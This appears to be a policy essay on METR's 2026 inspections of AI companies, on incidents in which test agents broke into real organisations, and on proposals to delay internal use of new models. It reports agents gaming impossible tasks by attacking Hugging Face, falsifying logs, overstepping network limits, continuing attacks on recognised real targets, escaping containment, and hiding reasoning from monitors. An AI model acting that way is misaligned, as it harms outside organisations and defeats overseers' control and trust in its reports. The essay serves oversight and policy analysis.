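Almost everything outsiders know about Mythos Preview's first weeks of use comes from Anthropic. During those same weeks, METR was trying out a form of outside inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published the results in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

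### An inspection of companies instead of models

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports had each covered particular models that the public could already use. The new assessment covered the whole company, as METR (2025) had planned the previous November. It wasn't tied to a release, so a company couldn't postpone it by not releasing a model. An inspection on this schedule can also cover a model that the company's own reporting omits, as Anthropic's February risk report omitted Mythos Preview.

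Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared unpublished information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR also ran its own tests, and used published system cards and the results of a separate exercise in which testers embedded at Anthropic had probed the company's defences.

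METR sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, as Delaney and colleagues do. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made the operation very hard to stop. METR expected agents to get substantially better within months at making such operations hard to stop, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

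### What the companies could hold back

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies could not veto the public report that followed, but each decided what unpublished information METR could use in it. A company could remove details or have METR make them anonymous. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

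Before approving its information, a company could also withdraw from the exercise without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. This right probably matters more than the right to redact, because withdrawing removes all the evidence about a company instead of a single detail, and the company with the worst results has the most reason to do it.

METR acknowledged these limits, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the four. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not important to its assessment. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the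 evaluation. That seems right, and it will stay true as long as companies can refuse an inspection without serious consequences.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a few staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than customers get. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but OpenAI reports that they found previously unknown flaws in an internal software service and got online on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

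Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

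Impossible tasks seem to have led to this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI thinks they attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. On either account, they were trying to do well on a test. Mythos Preview's unwanted actions had similarly been attempts to finish its tasks.

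Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Adler proposes logging all internal use, but the logs would be much less useful if agents could edit them.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

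- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting online without permission.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the software service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **5 July.** After the agents' activity had knocked the service offline, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before agents got online again.

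On 19 July, agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computing, in a test that involved a different unreleased model. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the first model's family, except for one little-used snapshot that it found and shut down six days later.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, far too many to read without help from AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and how OpenAI had handled its investigation. Outsiders would learn the most from these parts about how well the company controls its internal agents, but they have only OpenAI's account of them, which METR did not check. OpenAI could also redact any unpublished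 information except the general terms of the investigation.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The outside testing company Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available.

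The four models behaved rather differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company but stopped when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the model usually kept going.
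- **An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had changed its mind. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but it seemed to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

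The fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. If the company had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, the minimum for logs in its 2023 policy, it would probably never have found the case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

Meta and Google have published much less. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) says Meta released the model in July. Irregular called the misconfiguration the "exact same" fault as in Anthropic's tests, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune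 (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular notified the AI companies involved in late July, but Google confirmed the cases only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had found out. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said there was no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned. That may be correct, but Anthropic first made a similar judgement and changed it after weeks of experiments on the transcripts. Google has not published an analysis of that kind.

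Better-sealed tests would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Tests, training and ordinary work

All these break-ins happened while companies or their evaluators were testing models. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says they occurred during training and evaluation.

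Four days later, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

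There is less public evidence about agents doing ordinary work. The fullest account is still Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview. At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the company forum by itself. *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the advice was wrong and led to employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

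| Company and date | What the agents were doing | Unreleased models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January | Security tests | The research model and the early snapshot of Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, from 24 February | Mostly ordinary work | Mythos Preview, including early versions |
| Google, May | Security tests | Unknown; Google did not name the version |
| OpenAI, July | Security tests | The research model that led the attack, and another internal model |
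| Meta, disclosed in August | Security tests | Unclear; the company released Muse Spark 1.1 in July |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | An internal research model |
| Meta, 2026 | Ordinary work | Unknown |

The table can't show whether tests are more dangerous than ordinary work. Companies searched their test records very thoroughly after July, and models in security tests are instructed to break into something. An agent that oversteps while fixing a colleague's code is less likely to end up in another company's database, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

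### Would a gate on internal use have helped?

A gate on internal permissions would not have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so there were no important internal permissions to withhold. The permission that mattered was internet access, which nobody knew the models had. Requiring companies to test every model before internal use would lead to more tests of this kind, and to more accidents if the test environments were no better.

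A check on the test environment would have been more useful. In August, Anthropic asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also asked them to tell the model what it must not do, rather than what is impossible, and to run a live monitor that ends the test if the model goes out of bounds. Any one of these steps might have prevented some of the break-ins.

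Even if a gate couldn't have prevented the accidents, it might have detected the behaviour, depending on the conditions it tested. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. By the earlier rule of thumb, testers would need about 70,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs give a 96% chance of seeing such an action. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took one about 30% of the time, so testers would need nine runs for the same chance.

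This supports the earlier argument for recreating the situations in which models misbehave. It also has the same weakness, because Anthropic built the simulation after the accident. Before the accident, it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

OpenAI's case gives more support to requiring clearance. Its later review found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during part of its training, and that the model's unauthorised communication with other agents had become more serious. This evidence would have been a good reason to keep the model away from shared services, but OpenAI carried out the review only after the attack, so anyone deciding on the model's permissions before then would not have had it.

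Restricting permissions would not have been enough either. In early July OpenAI removed the shared login that the agents had used to leave each other messages, but within days the agents found another way to do it.

The restart on 7 July was probably the best opportunity. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to stop all such tests when agents took over an internal system during one, until someone had explained how and why, responders would have had to look into the messages before the agents went back to work. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, under which staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

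Both companies had been watching their internal coding agents more closely than their tests. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, and Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The 2025 proposals had drawn attention to the period between the end of testing and public release, but these accidents happened earlier. New York's original RAISE Act would not have covered them either, because its definition of "deploy" excluded evaluation. To cover such accidents, a clearance requirement would have to apply when a company first connects a model to tools, even for a test.

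The case for checking permissions is simpler for ordinary work. If Meta's agent had needed a person's approval before posting, the engineer could have read the advice first, though he or she might have believed it too.

### The report of tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The number comes from unnamed sources and is easy to misread.

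The total includes both failed and successful attempts, from both internal tests and real-world use. In some tests, people were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. So the total doesn't mean there were tens of thousands of incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

The figure is still plausible as a count of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't finish the task without escaping. Mills mentions that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and a million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts doesn't contradict the report, because Anthropic was looking for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. A model that tried to avoid a monitor inside the company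 would not have shown up.

The total alone can't support Mills's inference that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. We would also need to know how many attempts succeeded, how many happened outside tests, and how many runs there were altogether. However, some confirmed incidents did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

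Outsiders could settle much of this if they could read the records. Transluce, which evaluates AI models, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September, Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. These terms were broader than those of METR's investigation at OpenAI.

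Assessors who work inside a company can ask for more when the first evidence falls short. METR had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. Its early reports raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data and whether it was complete, so OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

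METR also worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that this concern influenced some of its wording and redactions.

Both companies gave METR access to records and staff but kept the power to decide whether to stop using a model. If a METR investigator at Anthropic thinks an agent should lose its access to training code, he or she can tell the company that day, but the agent keeps its access until Anthropic agrees.

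## Autumn 2026: how much internal use speeds up AI research

While METR was investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models, it was also measuring how fast those models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. An agent that speeds up research lets a company build the agent's successor sooner. It also widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows, even if the delay before release stays the same. If research moved at twice its earlier pace, the six weeks in which Anthropic had announced nothing about Claude Mythos Preview would bring as much progress as twelve weeks did before.

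A fault can also spread further before anyone finds it. Suppose a company discovers after three months that an agent has tampered with its training code. The sabotage has reached one successor if the company trains a new model every three months, but two if it trains one every six weeks, and the first may have helped build the second.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. METR took no payment,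 but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) highlights one especially useful item in those records, the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

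Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, which one could still argue for from the public models alone. Even well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

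### How to measure the pace of progress

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually get almost everything right and their scores stop rising. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale so that researchers can compare two models even if they never took the same test.

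Each model has a score and a date, and the slope of a line through these points measures the pace of progress. To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits a line with a bend and compares the slopes on either side. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does this with figures that Anthropic published in April. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. That ratio depends partly on where the analyst chooses to put the bend.

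In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have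 been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

These differences matter for the gap between internal use and public knowledge:

| Analysis | Speed-up | Former progress in a six-week gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 6.6 weeks |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 8.4 weeks |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 11.4 weeks |
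| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 17.4 weeks |

The choice of baseline could make Anthropic's speed-up look too small or too large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score from any developer began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Almost all of METR's baseline comes after that date, so Anthropic's speed-up may be on top of an earlier one. But Anthropic's progress seems to have been relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

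METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a program or another model can grade. Nobody knows how far it applies to messier work.

### What Anthropic removed

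METR had stronger evidence than the index, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists some of the redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on what that evidence meant. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled what it meant, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

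Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The results would have helped in judging whether internal use should need clearance. If most of the computing power goes to capabilities, a delay for clearance mainly postpones more powerful models, and the objection that it would hold back safety research is weaker.

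### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause with some confidence, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

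We can't separate these causes by looking at a rise in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models. A better kind of model can raise the scores even if AI did none of the research that produced that model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's 80% gives AI credit for something else. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, as well as to train the final model. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

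software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles too. The extra labour alone would have raised it by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%, so on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the increase. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

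The argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute in step with AI's help. If AI was the reason for the expansion, it is debatable what should get the credit. The gap between internal and public models is the same either way. But if Tadepalli is right, withholding a new agent would slow the company less than METR's figure suggests, because the researchers would keep their extra compute.

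### Why staff can be twelve times faster and progress only twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

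"Several times faster" is also hard to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, proposes a strict definition: AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy with no AI but employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

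Even if the polls are right about individual work, the company as a whole would speed up much less, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project.

1. A model improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts this at 2 to 3 times.
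2. Better algorithms require researchers and computers for experiments. If both matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so an improvement of 2 to 3 times requires researchers who work 4 to 9 times faster.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the help from AI has to keep growing, and Cotra suggests that it may now have to be about 10 times.

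Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the 12 times in the polls. But the 10 comes from a very simple model and the 12 from employees' impressions, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The calculation is more useful for showing that the two figures don't contradict each other.

The same is true of a single project. Suppose it takes ten days: six writing code, two waiting for experiments to run, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. An agent that writes code 12 times faster cuts the six days to half a day, so the project takes four and a half days and is only 2.2 times faster. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other four days would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster.

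### What Anthropic said before November

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's public statements on automated research, starting with the company's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

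METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. A company that only asks whether an agent can replace its researchers might miss an agent that makes them twice as fast.

By August, Anthropic had released a new risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it had doubled the pace.

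METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of that number, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

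METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as Chan and Huamani note. Readers learned this in November, almost four months after the date the report described. If research was moving at twice its earlier pace, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

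According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

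Staff don't have to stop using a model when it meets the threshold. The company's promises to delay development also depend on how far its competitors have got.

### What agents could not yet do alone

At Anthropic, agents were still mostly helping people do research. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that this could change soon.

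Agents can still speed up research despite this limit. In the ten-day project above, the researcher chooses the idea and decides whether the result means anything. An agent working alone would have to do both, and if it chose a bad idea, writing the code quickly would not make the result any better.

The 2025 scheming scenario assumed a model that could do research with little help, and on this evidence Anthropic did not yet have one in October 2026. But an agent can do harm without good research judgement. It can tamper with training code if it has permission to change the code and the skill to do so unnoticed, and companies were giving agents that permission because the agents were so useful for engineering. A test of independent research ability could therefore clear an agent that should not have had access to the training code.

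### What a delay costs a company that already has agents

The speed-up means a company loses more by waiting to use a new agent, though the increase is smaller than it first appears. The earlier break-even calculation counted all the work the new agent would have done during the delay. But the company can still use its old agents, so it loses only the difference between their work and what the new agent would have done.

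Suppose a company's existing agents let it work at 1.8 times its former pace, and a new model would raise this to 2 times (the numbers are invented). If the company waits ten days to use the model while checking it, it makes as much progress in that time as it formerly made in 18 days, instead of 20. At the new pace, it can make up the difference in one day, so the ten-day check delays it by one day.

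If the new model would instead raise the pace from 1.2 to 2, the company makes 12 days of former progress during the same check instead of 20, which sets it back by four days. The wait sets the company back most when a new model is much better than the last one, which is also when experience with the old model is the least reliable guide to what the new one will do.

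## November and December 2026: proposals to delay or license internal use

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. One idea under debate was to keep frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

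Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, which makes the debate credible but doesn't show how many employees share the doubts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. If so, the company has as much reason to worry about using these models internally as about releasing them.

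### How a release gate could concentrate risk

Suppose Heron, the invented research agent from earlier sections, fails its tests for public release. Under a law that covers only release, the developer can comply by not releasing Heron. Its researchers can still use Heron to build a successor, which will be more capable and may fail the same tests. After several rounds, the company could have models far more capable than any the public has seen, each built with help from a model that had failed a safety test.

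Outsiders would also learn less about these models. California's law would not require transparency reports for them, and they would have no record of public use like the one that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

Safeguards on internal use may also be weaker. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This can't be equally true of every company, since Anthropic had been monitoring its internal agents for months by then.

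Lost revenue would normally push a company to release its best model. But Mills describes how companies might avoid this pressure by selling products for business, science and mathematics while keeping their frontier models internal. AI Futures Project doubts that a company could keep an extremely capable, misaligned model internal for long. The company might release it because it appears safe or because of competition, or someone might steal the weights.

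Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it is responsible for its own use of models. It also said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's reply, as Mills reports it, doesn't address the worry that models might accumulate inside the company.

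### Ten days on an auditor's clock

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal use. A company would file a model snapshot's fingerprint with an auditor, and staff could then use the snapshot only for safety testing for a set number of days. Legislators would start with 10 days and might raise this to 90. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because some problems, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or during very long tasks, take longer to find in more capable models.

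The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's weights. The company can file it without handing over the model, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code. If the company changes the weights at all, the code changes too. An auditor can later recalculate the code from the model that staff are using and check whether, and when, the company filed a fingerprint for that exact model.

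Training can continue during the wait. Wang considered also blocking the training of the next snapshot, but thought companies would submit fewer snapshots for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay and could produce a larger jump afterwards. Under her version, a company that files a snapshot every week always has one available that is between 10 and 17 days old, so internal use lags behind training but never stops.

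The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any snapshot in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, though Wang hasn't decided what it should be.

### Only models the public can use

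In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. The AI Futures Project had suggested in June that companies release their most capable models before using them for research, and Brinton's proposal would make this a general rule. Brinton thinks the delay between internal use and release leaves the public uninformed and worsens the race between companies.

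He uses METR's data on Anthropic to measure the internal models' lead over the public ones, which averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index between late February and late September 2026. That is about nine weeks of progress at the pace of 28.8 points a year implied by Anthropic's April figures, or nearly four months at the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year. These conversions are rough because Anthropic may have adjusted its index between April and November.

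Brinton doesn't expect his rule to slow AI development enough by itself. It appeals to him because it is clear and would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China.

### Research with nine-month-old models

On 5 August, AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies do AI research only with models that had finished training a certain time earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This would slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI, and postpone when a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

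This was one of four tentative options that the group worked out in less than a week. The others were a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for openly published safety work, and a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026), two members of the group, later described a variant that would also allow a newer model if it was no more capable than the models of nine months earlier. A company could then replace an old model with a better-behaved one straight away. They thought capping the share of computing power that goes into capabilities research would be about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would do more over the long term.

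### Anthropic tries fourteen days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a fourth rule on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for laws that include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

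Anthropic itself promised to try a shorter wait, which it called an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait at least 14 days before using it for capabilities research (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Wang proposes a wait to give testers time to find faults, while Amodei and AI Futures Project propose one mainly to slow AI research. The purpose affects how long the wait should be. The earlier break-even formula counted each day of delay as a loss, but for people who think AI research is moving dangerously fast, slower research is a benefit in itself, so a long wait can be worthwhile even if the tests find nothing.

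Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated a 60-day wait and found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is fairly small because researchers keep working with the best model already available to them, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

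Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are similar. He expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. Both analyses use AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland assumed that, from January 2027, the longer wait would apply to every small improvement, while Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models.

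Anthropic also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on the day the essay came out. Lifland puts the delay to the pre-training run at six weeks. Because the company's other research continued, he estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The comparison suggests that briefly restricting the use of each new model slows progress more than a single long delay to training.

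Häggström considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because some research would continue during each wait.

### Mythos Preview under each rule

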